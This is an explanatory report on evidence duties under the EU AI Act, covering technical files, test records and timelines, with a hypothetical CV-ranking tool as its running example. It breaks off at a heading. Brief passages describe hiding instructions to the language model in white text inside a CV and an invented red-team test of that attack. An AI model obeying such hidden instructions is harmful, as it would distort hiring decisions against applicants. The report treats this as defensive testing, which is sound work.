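# Pre-deployment evidence under the EU AI Act: documentation, evaluation records and human review

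## The Act's risk categories, duties and dates

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties begin in stages that run to August 2028. The Act bans some uses of AI, regulates "high-risk" systems, and leaves most other uses alone. High-risk systems include software that selects job applicants or guides a surgical robot. Their developers will have to assess them before release and keep written proof of the assessment. This pre-deployment evidence consists of a technical file describing the system, records of its tests, and records of human reviewers' judgments. Developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have separate evidence requirements.

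*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It appeared in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July and took effect three days later. The regulation postponed the heaviest duties, removed machinery from the Act's main regime and added bans on sexual deepfakes. Guidance written before summer 2026 often gives outdated dates.

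### Providers and deployers

Most of the duties fall on the provider. Article 3 of the Act defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and then places it on the EU market or puts it into service under its own name, whether or not it charges. A deployer is an organisation or professional that uses an AI system under its own authority. Someone who uses a chatbot at home is neither. A bank that builds a credit-scoring program for its own branches is both a provider and a deployer.

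The provider assesses the system against its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in the instructions, the technical file and the sales material. A test of how well a program sorts invoices does not show how well it would handle job applications. A provider cannot narrow the intended purpose by describing a more limited use in the technical file than in the sales material, because the definition covers both.

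Roles can also change after release. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on someone else's, or if it changes the purpose of an ordinary system in a way that makes it high-risk. The 2026 amendments list what the first provider must then give the new one: enough documentation to assess compliance, an account of known limitations and failure modes, and technical access for testing. The first provider is exempt if it had clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. A firm that repurposes an off-the-shelf program may therefore have to produce full documentation for a system whose training and testing it never saw.

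### The risk categories

The Act defines an AI system as software or a machine that infers from its inputs how to produce a prediction, a text, a recommendation or a decision. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, sorts these systems into four levels of risk. Separate rules apply to general-purpose models.

The Act's highest risk category is prohibited practices. The Commission counts nine, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. The ninth, added by the Omnibus, covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It applies to purpose-built "nudification" apps, and also to a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material out of it and the provider has no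 adequate safeguards.

A system can be classed as high-risk by either of two routes. The product route, in Article 6(1), requires two conditions. First, the AI must be a product covered by one of the EU product laws in Annex I (on medical devices, toys or lifts, for instance), or a safety component of such a product. Second, that law must require a third party to assess the product before sale. The Omnibus slightly narrowed the first condition. A component now counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. A feature that serves only convenience or performance does not count unless its failure would be dangerous.

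The second condition has drawn the sharper criticism. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) recorded which assessment procedures each Annex I law allows for which products. They object that these laws set the level of scrutiny by the dangers of the product, without accounting for what AI adds to them. If the product law requires no third-party assessment, the AI inside is not high-risk, however much it raises the danger. Their example is custom-made medical software that informs diagnosis or treatment, where a wrong decision could kill. Medical device law puts such software in its highest risk class but exempts it from third-party assessment because it is custom-made and not an implant, so the AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply to it either. Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's accreditation body, grant that the product laws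 secure safety by other means. But those means were mostly designed for products without AI and, according to recital 64 of the Act, may miss risks specific to it.

The Omnibus moved the EU's Machinery Regulation from Section A of Annex I to Section B, which also covers vehicles and aircraft, to avoid overlap with the AI Act. Hardly any of the AI Act's duties apply directly to Section B products, and the sector's own law sets the requirements instead. An AI safety component in an industrial press can still be high-risk, but the Machinery Regulation will set its manufacturer's duties. The Commission must add these duties to the regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, which must reflect the AI Act's requirements and apply by 2 August 2028. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must also specify where a Section A law already protects people equally well, and it may limit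 the AI Act's duties there.

The Annex III route classifies systems by area of use, not by product. The annex covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. It lists particular uses within these areas, and a system intended for one of them is high-risk unless it qualifies for a narrow exemption for minor tasks in Article 6(3).

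A hypothetical software company sells employers a tool that ranks job applicants. It scores each applicant by comparing their CV with the job description, then shows the recruiter a list with the best matches on top. The recruiter decides whom to interview and can ignore the list. The company built the tool on a language model licensed from another firm and plans to release the tool in January 2028. The company is the provider, and each employer that uses the tool is a deployer. Annex III, point 4(a), covers systems intended for recruitment or selection, including those that filter applications and evaluate candidates, so the tool is high-risk even though the recruiter can override it. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked cases, classes an almost identical tool as high-risk because its rankings are a primary input to the decision. The same page excludes from point 4(a)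 a program that ranks vacancies for a jobseeker and shows the result to nobody else.

Below the high-risk level, Article 50 imposes transparency duties. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine, and must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text as artificially generated. Deployers of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation systems must inform the people exposed to them. Smuha's introduction to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* traces the chatbot rule to the risk of impersonation or deceit. A system can be subject to both transparency and high-risk duties, as a chatbot that interviews job applicants and scores their answers would be.

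All other systems, such as spam filters and video games, need no conformity assessment or file. Their providers and deployers must still take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. This duty, which the Omnibus softened in 2026, does not require any particular level of knowledge.

The Act regulates general-purpose models separately. These models can do many different tasks competently and can be built into many different systems. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on them; Parliament and the Council added one during the negotiations. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, describes the Act as regulating systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Every provider of a general-purpose model must provide documentation, with some exemptions for open-source releases. Providers of the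 largest models, which the Act presumes to carry "systemic risk", must also evaluate them and assess the large-scale harm they could do.

A single product can thus involve two providers, each with its own body of evidence. In the recruitment example, the firm behind the language model is responsible for the model, and the software company is responsible for the ranking tool. The model firm's evidence cannot replace the software company's, since general tests of a language model are unlikely to show whether it ranks nurses or welders fairly. Article 25(4), as amended, requires the two firms to agree in writing what information and technical access the supplier will give. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt from that rule, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

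### Assessment by the provider, checks by the authorities

The Act borrows its method from product safety law. Since 2008 the EU has used a common template for such laws, the New Legislative Framework. Under it, the manufacturer of a toy or a lift checks the product against the legal requirements, draws up a declaration that it complies and attaches the CE mark. The manufacturer can then sell the product throughout the Union without a general licence from a ministry. Authorities inspect products once they are on the market and can ask to see the documents that support the declaration.

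A conformity assessment establishes whether a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements. For systems under points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include recruitment systems, the provider carries out the assessment alone, through a procedure called internal control. Providers of biometric systems may choose internal control only if they fully apply harmonised standards, which are officially recognised European technical standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise they must use a notified body, an independent organisation designated for the task. Regulated products follow the procedure in their own product law. A system that is substantially modified later needs a new assessment.

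The company with the ranking tool will therefore release it without any official having approved it, and the only certificate will be the declaration the company signed itself. Jacobs and colleagues note legal scholars' long-standing complaint that EU law entrusts conformity assessment to private bodies hired by the firms they assess. Under internal control, no outside body reviews the file at all. The first person to read it sceptically may be an inspector, possibly years after release, so it matters a great deal what the file contains and whether someone else can check it.

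That inspector will usually come from a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks AI systems on the market. A provider must demonstrate that its high-risk system conforms when a national authority makes a reasoned request. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. The Omnibus also gave it exclusive charge of AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, made the underlying general-purpose model, and of AI systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities keep some systems of the first kind, including those in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. A national authority supervises the ranking tool because its provider licenses the model from an unrelated firm. If that firm had built the tool itself, the AI Office would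 supervise it, since recruitment is not among the exceptions.

Other bodies can also obtain the evidence. An authority that protects fundamental rights, such as an equality body looking into discrimination in hiring, may request the documentation under Article 77. Since the amendments, it sends the request to the market surveillance authority, but it can still ask the company directly where other laws allow. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees systems that the EU's own institutions use. Where a notified body takes part, it examines the evidence before release.

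### What applies in December 2026

The original prohibitions and the Act's definitions have applied since 2 February 2025. The duties on general-purpose models followed on 2 August 2025. For models already on the market before that day, the Knowledge Centre Data & Society's *EU AI Act timeline* gives a deadline of 2 August 2027.

Article 50 and enforcement both began to apply on 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, authorities can now enforce the rules on general-purpose models, prohibitions, transparency and AI literacy. Providers whose content generators were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. The bans on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material took effect on that later date, as the Commission announced in *AI Act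 ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. Under the amended Article 113, they will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, sixteen months after the original date of 2 August 2026. They will apply to systems on the product route from 2 August 2028, twelve months after the original date of 2 August 2027 recorded in FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The Omnibus entered into force six days before the original date for Annex III systems.

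The dates were delayed mainly because the technical standards were late. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies to deliver them by April 2025. When they missed that deadline, it set another for August 2025, which they also missed. According to the European Parliament note, they had published one standard, on quality management, by October 2026. According to the recitals of the Omnibus, member states were also slow to set up their authorities and assessment arrangements, and keeping the old date would have raised costs without justification. The new dates are fixed whether or not the standards are ready, so providers may have to write their files without the full set.

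A provider's working deadline also comes earlier than the legal one. The company in the example plans to release its tool in January 2028 and must have the evidence by then, so it will need to settle its test plan and collect its data during 2027.

### Systems already on the market

A provider can avoid the high-risk duties for a time by releasing a system early. Under Article 111(2), those duties apply to a system placed on the market or put into service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The Omnibus clarified that this date test applies to the first unit of a given type and model. A provider that lawfully sold one copy before the date can therefore keep selling copies of the same design without a technical file or a conformity assessment. The Act's prohibitions still apply to these systems.

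If the company moved the release of its ranking tool up to October 2027, it could still sell the tool to private employers in 2029 without having to prepare a file. Whether the tool stayed exempt would depend largely on how authorities read "significant", because providers revise software constantly. Recital 177 of the original Act equates the term in substance with "substantial modification", which Article 3 defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in its first conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A tool from before the deadline never had a first conformity assessment, so an inspector would have no agreed baseline for assessing a retrained model or a new scoring method. A careful provider would keep dated records of the design as it stood on 2 December 2027 so that it could later prove the design had not changed.

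The exception ends sooner for high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities. Their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. A version of the ranking tool made for a state employment service would need its file by that date.

The table sets out the categories with the evidence each one calls for.

| Category | Evidence owed before release | Applies from |
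|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | No set file; proof of purpose or safeguards where a ban depends on them | 2 February 2025; sexual deepfakes and child abuse material, 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk, Annex III | Technical file, test records, quality management system, conformity assessment, signed declaration | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk, product route | The same, within the product's own assessment procedure | 2 August 2028 |
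| High-risk, machinery | Requirements the Commission has to add to the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency duties (Article 50) | No set file; proof on request that notices and marks work | 2 August 2026; marking by older content generators, 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | Model documentation; with systemic risk, also evaluations and a risk assessment | 2 August 2025; older models, 2 August 2027 |
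| All other systems | None | – |

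## The technical documentation of a high-risk system

A provider must draw up technical documentation, also called the technical file, before it releases a high-risk system. The file describes the system's purpose, how the provider built it, how it performed in tests and what risks remain. Article 11 of the Act sets the standard for the file, and Annex IV lists its minimum contents under nine points. These contents include test reports, the assessment of human oversight and a copy of the declaration of conformity.

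### The test in Article 11

Under Article 11(1), the technical documentation must "demonstrate" that the system complies with the requirements for high-risk systems. It must also give national authorities and notified bodies the information they need to assess that compliance, "in a clear and comprehensive form". The requirements, in Articles 8 to 15, cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, information for deployers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The amendments in the Official Journal of the European Union left the Article 11(1) test unchanged and widened only the relief for smaller firms.

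A provider does not demonstrate compliance merely by describing its procedures. If the company behind the ranking tool writes that it "tested the tool for bias", an inspector learns that some test took place, but cannot judge the tool without knowing which groups the company compared, how large a difference it found and why it accepted that difference. Presentation also matters, because nobody could assess compliance from ten thousand pages of raw logs, even if they contained all of this information.

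Annex IV requires the information it lists "as applicable to the relevant AI system". The company can leave out the photographs required for physical products, but it must add anything else its case for compliance depends on.

AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, has published a guide to the technical documentation, developed from the country's pilot scheme for companies preparing for the Act. The guide is not binding, and AESIA plans to revise it to take account of the Digital Omnibus. It organises the nine points of Annex IV under twelve headings, mainly by splitting the third point, and ends with a questionnaire for checking a draft. One of its two running examples is a system for deciding employee promotions, which falls in the same Annex III area as the ranking tool.

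### Annex IV applied to the ranking tool

Point 1 is a general description of the system. It covers the intended purpose, the provider's name, the version, the other software the system works with, the hardware, the user interface and the instructions for use. The company might write that the tool ranks applicants for one advertised post, from CVs in English or German, for a trained recruiter who reviews the list. It should also state excluded uses, such as rejecting applicants automatically or choosing whom to promote. In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario (2026) recommends stating the target population, the conditions of use and the excluded uses in terms specific enough to test.

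The instructions for use are the part of the documentation that employers will receive. Article 13 requires the instructions to state the system's purpose, its accuracy and the circumstances that reduce it, its performance for particular groups where appropriate, the input it needs, the oversight measures and how to collect its logs. They must also warn of foreseeable misuse that could create risks. If the technical file records that the tool does badly at ranking CVs with two-column layouts and the instructions omit this, the file is evidence that the company breached Article 13.

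Point 2 covers the system's design and development. The company has to explain the general logic of the tool, what it is designed to optimise, the main design choices and the assumptions behind them, including assumptions about the people it will rank. A tool tuned to predict past hiring decisions will tend to reproduce those employers' preferences, while one tuned to recruiters' fresh gradings will reproduce the graders' views. The company must also record any trade-off it made to comply. Suppose it chose to score each listed job requirement separately so that recruiters could check the parts of a score, but this made the tool less accurate for applicants whose relevant experience the advertisement did not mention. It would record how much accuracy it lost and why it accepted the loss.

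Point 2 also covers the architecture, the computing resources and any third-party components, so this part of the documentation gives the name and version of the licensed language model. The remaining items are the test procedures and reports, an assessment of the oversight measures, and the cybersecurity measures. One obvious attack on a tool that reads CVs is to hide an instruction to the language model in white text on a white page.

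The data entry describes where the training data came from and how it was selected, labelled and cleaned. For the ranking tool, the labels deserve the most attention. The company would say who graded the sample applications, what instructions the graders had, how often they disagreed and who settled the disagreements. If the only label was "hired" or "not hired", the company should say so in the file, because that label records employers' past decisions, not applicants' suitability. The company probably cannot describe the licensed model's training data in this detail, so it can only pass on what its supplier has disclosed and say where the gaps are.

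To check for ethnic bias, the company may need data on applicants' ethnic origin, which EU law treats as a special category of personal data. Article 4a, which the Omnibus added, allows providers to process such data if strictly necessary, under six conditions. For instance, the company must first establish that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, and give the reasons in its processing records. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first, so the evidence in the file has to be understandable without the underlying data.

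Point 3 covers the system's capabilities and limits, including its accuracy for the specific groups on which it is meant to be used. The provider must also list foreseeable unintended outcomes and sources of risk, the oversight measures and the specifications for input data. For the ranking tool, known limits might include difficulty interpreting career breaks, foreign qualifications and job titles that vary between countries. Point 4 requires the provider to justify its performance metrics. If recruiters mostly read the first ten names, a metric averaged over a list of four hundred may hide errors in those ten places.

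Point 5 is the record of the risk-management process that Article 9 requires throughout the system's life. The provider identifies known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimates them for the intended use and foreseeable misuse, and adopts measures against them. It should remove or reduce risks through design where technically feasible, control those it cannot eliminate, and inform and train deployers. The remaining risk must be acceptable. One entry for the ranking tool might concern parental leave, because the tool marks down gaps in employment and this disadvantages women more often than men. The company stops using employment dates in the score, tests again, records the remaining difference and names the person who judged it acceptable. Another entry would cover an employer that rejects everyone who scores below 50 without reading their applications.

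Point 6 lists the changes the provider has made to the system during its life. Point 7 lists the harmonised standards the provider applied and, where it applied none, the other means by which it met the requirements. Most of these standards are not yet available, so for now this entry would mostly describe the provider's own solutions. AESIA suggests several international standards as references in the meantime, including ISO/IEC 23894 on risk management, but following them does not create a presumption of conformity. Point 8 is a copy of the declaration of conformity.

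Under point 9, the company describes how it will monitor the tool after release and includes the monitoring plan required by Article 72. A useful plan would name the data employers will send back, the measures the company will calculate from them and how often, and the values that will trigger an investigation. The Omnibus replaced a mandatory template for these plans with guidance that includes a voluntary one. The Commission must publish the guidance by 2 September 2027, four months before the company plans to release its tool.

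The same entry can satisfy the headings of Annex IV and still be of little use to an inspector. The following examples are invented.

| Entry | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | "Supports HR teams in talent decisions" | "Ranks external applicants for one advertised non-executive post, from CVs in English or German. Not for automatic rejection or promotion" |
| Data labelling | "Experts labelled high-quality data" | "Two recruiters graded each of 6,000 applications against written criteria. They disagreed on 14%, and a third recruiter decided" |
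| Known limits | "Results may vary with CV quality" | "Ranks applicants with non-EU nursing diplomas an average of nine places too low. Recruiters must review these applications by hand" |
| Planned changes | "We improve the model continuously" | "Monthly update of the job-title list. Release only if the tests in annex C stay within the stated limits" |

An inspector could check any of the strong entries and find it false, for instance by counting the recruiters' disagreements or running a set of nursing applications, but no result would contradict the weak entries. Strong entries also carry more risk for the company because they can admit defects, as the nursing entry does. But Annex IV requires providers to disclose a system's limits, and a defect the company has recorded and dealt with is easier to defend than one an inspector discovers.

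### Tracing a requirement to its evidence

A reader of the file should be able to find, for any legal requirement, the claim that the system meets it, how the provider checked that claim, and the result. Translating the requirement into a claim is often the hardest step, because the Act's wording is abstract. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy but gives no figure.

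In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) group the Act's duties for high-risk systems under eleven requirements. Seven come from the ethics guidelines of an earlier EU expert group, and the other four are quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record keeping. They split each requirement into sub-requirements and give methods for verifying them, drawn from international standards, auditing manuals, data protection law and research papers. Each method is either a control, which checks that a procedure or safeguard exists, or a test, which measures how the system behaves. Each applies to one or more of the data, the model, the provider's processes and the final product.

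Applied to the ranking tool, with invented results, the scheme gives chains such as these.

| Requirement | Claim | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14, human oversight | A recruiter can shortlist any applicant, whatever the rank | Manual override (control; processes and final product) | Walk-through of version 1.0: works on desktop, missing on the phone app, since added |
| Article 15, accuracy | Recruiters find about 80% of applicants with a score of 80 suitable | Model calibration (test; model) | 81% overall, 66% for nursing posts, which the company then excluded from the intended purpose |
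| Article 15, cybersecurity | Hidden text in a CV does not improve its rank | Red teaming, or simulated attack (test; processes and final product) | 22 of 300 altered CVs rose; one still rose after a filter was added |

Sorting the evidence this way helps reveal gaps. A file that contains only controls shows how well the company is organised but not how the tool ranks people. If every test targets the model, no one has measured what recruiters see on screen.

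Buscemi and colleagues list seven methods for human oversight, all of them controls, whereas five of their seven methods for robustness are tests. A provider that followed the list could confirm that an override button exists without finding out whether recruiters notice bad rankings and use it. Buscemi and colleagues do not present their mapping as exhaustive, so a provider can fill this gap with a user trial.

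### Deriving requirements from the documentation

A small company may not know which of the Act's duties apply to its system or what they mean for it. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026) evaluates TERE4AI, an open-source tool designed to work this out from the system's own documentation. The tool stores the amended Act as a network of individual duties, permissions and exemptions, each linked to its exact wording. A language model searches the documentation for 44 facts, such as the system's area of use and degree of autonomy. It must support each fact with a quotation from the text, and a person can correct it. An ordinary program, not a language model, then determines the risk category. The language model then writes requirements for the system, citing the provisions behind each one, and a second language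 model checks them.

In November 2026, the researchers applied TERE4AI to two of 128 public software repositories: a tool that ranks CVs for hiring and a program that analyses medical scans. TERE4AI generated 126 requirements for the hiring tool and 124 for the scan program. Five researchers in AI ethics then rated a random sample of 37 requirements, all concerning Articles 9 to 15. A majority rated all 37 highly for correctness and completeness and 35 highly for clarity, and judged 36 to be specific to the system. TERE4AI had classed both systems as high-risk. All five raters agreed about the hiring tool. For the scan program, three agreed, one thought it was prohibited and one could not tell.

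These ratings show little more than that the output is plausible. Almost every score was 4 or 5 out of 5, so the ratings cannot separate better requirements from worse ones. A standard measure of agreement between the raters was close to zero. The raters were not lawyers, and they compared each requirement only with the provisions TERE4AI cited for it, so a duty the tool had missed could not lower a score. The second language model agreed with the majority on correctness and completeness exactly as often as a checker that approved everything would have.

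The few complaints were mostly that TERE4AI had turned conditional provisions, such as rules on real-world trials, into requirements without checking whether the conditions held. Such software could give the company with the ranking tool a first list for the left-hand column of the table above, but someone with legal training would have to remove the requirements that don't apply. The company would still have to produce the claims, methods and results.

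### Versions and substantial modification

A technical file describes one version of a system. Annex IV requires it to state that version, its relation to earlier ones, and the versions of the relevant software. The ranking tool combines the licensed language model, the company's instructions to that model, the scoring rules and the screens. These parts change at different speeds, and changing any of them can alter a ranking. "Version 1.0" should therefore refer to one exact combination, and every test report should name it. If the model's supplier replaces the model without changing its product name, the company may be selling a tool that its file no longer describes.

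Minor changes require only an update to the file. A substantial modification produces a legally new system that needs its own conformity assessment. Under Recital 128, a new operating system or software architecture may have this effect. The definition in Article 3(23) covers a change by which compliance "is affected", while the recital covers one that "may affect" it. If the company retrains the tool and all the test results stay the same, it could argue from the article that no new assessment is due, and an inspector could argue the opposite from the recital. The article is the binding text, but courts use recitals to interpret it. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, an undated list of guidance on the Act, includes guidelines on substantial modification, but they do not appear to have been published by early December 2026.

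If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation at the first assessment are not substantial modifications. For example, the company could specify that it will retrain the tool twice a year on new applications, using the same labelling method, and release the retrained version only if it passes the same tests. A statement such as "We improve the model continuously" would probably not qualify, because it doesn't specify which changes it covers.

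Ferrario, a philosopher, argues that these rules depend on judgments about a system's identity that the Act only partly explains. He imagines a hospital system that sorts emergency patients by priority. After a disease outbreak, the provider retrains it overnight for about a month, adds fairness rules and changes the explanations it gives, while the hospital's engineers make further changes. The provider insists it is still the same system, but many of the doctors disagree. The rules on substantial modification at least address this case.

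Ferrario finds no comparable test for deciding whether two systems on the market at the same time are the same. The company might sell the ranking tool under two names, with different screens, and let each employer adjust the scoring weights. It would then be unclear which other versions the company must correct if an inspector finds discrimination at one employer, and whether tests of one version count as evidence for another. Ferrario proposes treating two systems as the same only if they have the same function, come with the same commitments on matters such as accuracy and fairness, and currently meet those commitments to the same degree.

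He suggests measuring that degree by combining the separate results into one overall level, so that a small decline in one respect need not trigger a new assessment. This part of the proposal fits the Act less well because Articles 9 to 15 impose separate requirements, and a company could hardly offset worse treatment of older applicants with better cybersecurity. His checklist is useful without the overall level. The provider would use it to record configuration identifiers, metrics, acceptance limits and the scope within which evidence carries over from one version to another. For the ranking tool, the provider would list the scoring weights that each test covered and either block all others or test them too.

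### Information from suppliers

The company cannot write the whole file from its own knowledge, because it licenses the language model. Article 25(4) leaves the details of the written agreement to the company and the model firm. The company could model the agreement on Article 25(2), which requires the first provider of a repurposed system to give the new provider documentation, information on known failure modes and access for testing. That requirement does not bind a firm that only supplies a component.

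The documentation should identify the model version and describe its training data in as much detail as the supplier can provide. Known failure modes might include a tendency to favour whichever CV comes first in a batch, or weaker results in German than in English. The company needs access to a fixed version so that it can repeat its tests, and notice before the supplier changes or withdraws that version. Under separate rules, providers of general-purpose models must also give some information to firms that build on those models.

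Under the Act, the company, not the model firm, remains responsible for the ranking tool's compliance, even if the firm provides too little information. Writing "the supplier did not disclose this" in the file explains why information is missing but does not supply it. The company can partly compensate by testing how the model behaves on the ranking task. If it still cannot show compliance, it needs a different supplier.

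### The simplified form for smaller firms

Small and medium-sized enterprises, broadly those with fewer than 250 staff, may provide the Annex IV information in a simplified manner. The Omnibus extended this option to small mid-caps, which have fewer than 750 staff. The Commission must create a form for this, and firms that choose the option must use it. Notified bodies must accept the form in conformity assessments.

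The form simplifies how a firm presents the information required by Annex IV, but the same paragraph of Article 11 still requires the file to demonstrate compliance. Only notified bodies must accept the form, and they play no part in assessing a recruitment tool. A market surveillance authority that received a completed form could presumably still ask for the evidence behind it.

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published either the form or final guidelines on meeting the requirements of Articles 8 to 15. The amended article sets no deadline for the form. The Omnibus sets a date of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on combining those requirements with EU product law, but these will be of little help to a recruitment company. A small firm that plans to release a system in early 2028 would do best to draft its file directly from Annex IV and transfer the contents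 to the form later.

### Keeping the file for ten years

Under Article 18, the provider must keep the file available to national authorities for ten years after it places the system on the market or puts it into service. The same period applies to the quality management documents, the declaration of conformity and any decisions of a notified body. If the ranking tool goes on sale in January 2028, the company must keep its first file until January 2038. A substantially modified version counts as a new system and has a separate ten-year period. Member states decide how the documents stay available if the provider goes bankrupt or closes.

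The company therefore has to keep old versions of the file as well as the current one. If an applicant rejected in 2029 complained in 2031, a file overwritten in 2030 would not describe the tool that ranked them. Keeping the documents may not be enough, because nobody could repeat the tests without a working copy of the software, and the Act does not expressly require the provider to preserve one for each version.

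### The deployer's fundamental rights impact assessment

Some deployers must write their own assessment before they use a high-risk system. Article 27 applies to public bodies, to private companies that provide public services, and to firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A state employment service that buys the ranking tool must prepare an assessment, but a supermarket chain does not have to. The service must describe how and how often it will use the tool, which groups the tool will affect, how it could harm them, how staff will oversee it, and what the service will do if harm occurs. Deployers that have already covered some of this in a data protection impact assessment may refer to that assessment or copy in the relevant parts.

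The duty begins on 2 December 2027. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the draft questionnaire is open for comment until 15 January 2027. Once it is final, deployers will have to use it and notify the market surveillance authority of the results.

Article 27 requires deployers to take account of the provider's instructions for use when they identify possible harms, so their assessment draws on what the provider has disclosed. If the instructions do not mention that the tool ranks foreign nurses too low, an employment service in a region that recruits nurses from abroad is unlikely to identify the problem in its written assessment.

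### Documentation in practice

Providers do not yet have to write Annex IV files, so most studies of documentation so far have looked at what developers publish voluntarily. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on the sharing platform Hugging Face. A model card is a short document about a model's uses, training and limits. Developers filled in the training section most consistently. They most often left out environmental impact, limitations and evaluation, and the last two are central to Annex IV.

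More recent surveys cover large companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gave 13 developers of general-purpose models a score out of 100 for the information they disclose. The average was 40, down from 58 a year earlier, and scores ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. The index had changed some of its questions and added companies, which accounts for an unknown part of the fall. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* examined 30 AI agents and found that most of their developers published little about safety and evaluations. Both indexes measure public disclosure. Technical files go to the authorities, so a company with a low score may still hold good internal records.

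For the TERE4AI study, Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues chose repositories whose documentation stated the facts that decide the risk category. Even so, TERE4AI could not find 38 of the 44 facts it looked for in the hiring tool's three documentation files, or 39 of them for the scan program. Some of these gaps are harmless, since several of the facts concern prohibited practices that the writer of a software manual would have no reason to mention. Neither set of documents was meant to be a technical file, but the result suggests that a company cannot assemble an Annex IV file late in development from the documents it already has. It would have to reconstruct its labelling instructions and the reasons for its design choices from memory, if the people who made those choices still work there.

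### The limits of documents

A reader of the technical file cannot tell whether it describes the software that employers are using. Five of the 18 sampled requirements that TERE4AI wrote for the hiring tool referred to particular program files, and none of the experts opened them. An inspector who reads only the technical file of the ranking tool would not have seen its code either. To find out whether the tool really ignores employment dates, someone would have to inspect the code or submit two CVs that differ only in their dates.

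Omissions are harder to detect than false statements. If the company ran five bias tests and filed only the three with good results, the file might look complete. An inspector can find some omissions by comparing the test plan with the reports, the risk record with the instructions for use, and the dates of the documents with the release date. These checks work best if the company wrote the plan before it saw any results and kept the original.

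The file also contains little information about the people who will use the tool. The company can document that it instructs recruiters to read beyond the first ten names and displays an on-screen reminder to do so. Someone would have to observe recruiters at work to find out whether they follow this advice when they have one afternoon to review four hundred applications.

Three civil society groups have raised similar doubts about the most powerful general-purpose models. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they point out that the most demanding duties on these models rest on the providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, including reported evaluation results. National authorities will need a similar capacity for recruitment tools, whose providers also assess themselves.

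## Test records and measured results

Many claims in a technical file are about how a system behaves, and only a test can support them. A test record contains the documents that someone else would need in order to check such a test: the plan, a description of the data, the logs, the results and a signed report. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to run tests and keep these documents, but it largely lets providers decide what to measure and which results are good enough.

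### The testing duties

Under Article 9, a provider must test a high-risk system to find the right measures against its risks. The tests must also ensure that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose and meets the Act's requirements. The provider can test at any stage of development but must do so before release. Article 9(8) requires it to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose.

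A metric is the quantity the provider measures, such as the share of qualified applicants whom the ranking tool places too low. The Act does not define "probabilistic threshold", but the term most naturally means a limit on how often an error may occur. The provider has to set the metric and the threshold before testing, because a company that has already seen its results can usually find some metric on which its product does well.

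Article 10 requires test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the groups of people on whom the provider intends the system to be used, and it must reflect the places and settings of use. Applications to software firms in Berlin would be poor test data for a tool that rural hospitals will use to rank nurses. The provider also has to examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and identify gaps that prevent compliance. Under Article 10(6), these standards apply to the test data even if the system is developed without training a model.

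Article 15 sets requirements for the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems. Robustness is resilience to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings, while cybersecurity is resilience to outsiders who try to alter how the system works. For example, robustness covers how the tool handles a CV garbled by a bad scanner, and cybersecurity covers how it handles one that an applicant garbled to rank higher. The company might test robustness with scanned pages, spelling mistakes and CVs cut off halfway, and by simulating a failure of the service that runs the licensed language model.

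Systems that keep learning after release need a further test, because Article 15 requires providers to reduce the risk of biased outputs feeding back into the system. If the company retrained its tool on employers' shortlists, the tool would learn mainly from applicants it had ranked near the top.

### The parts of a test record

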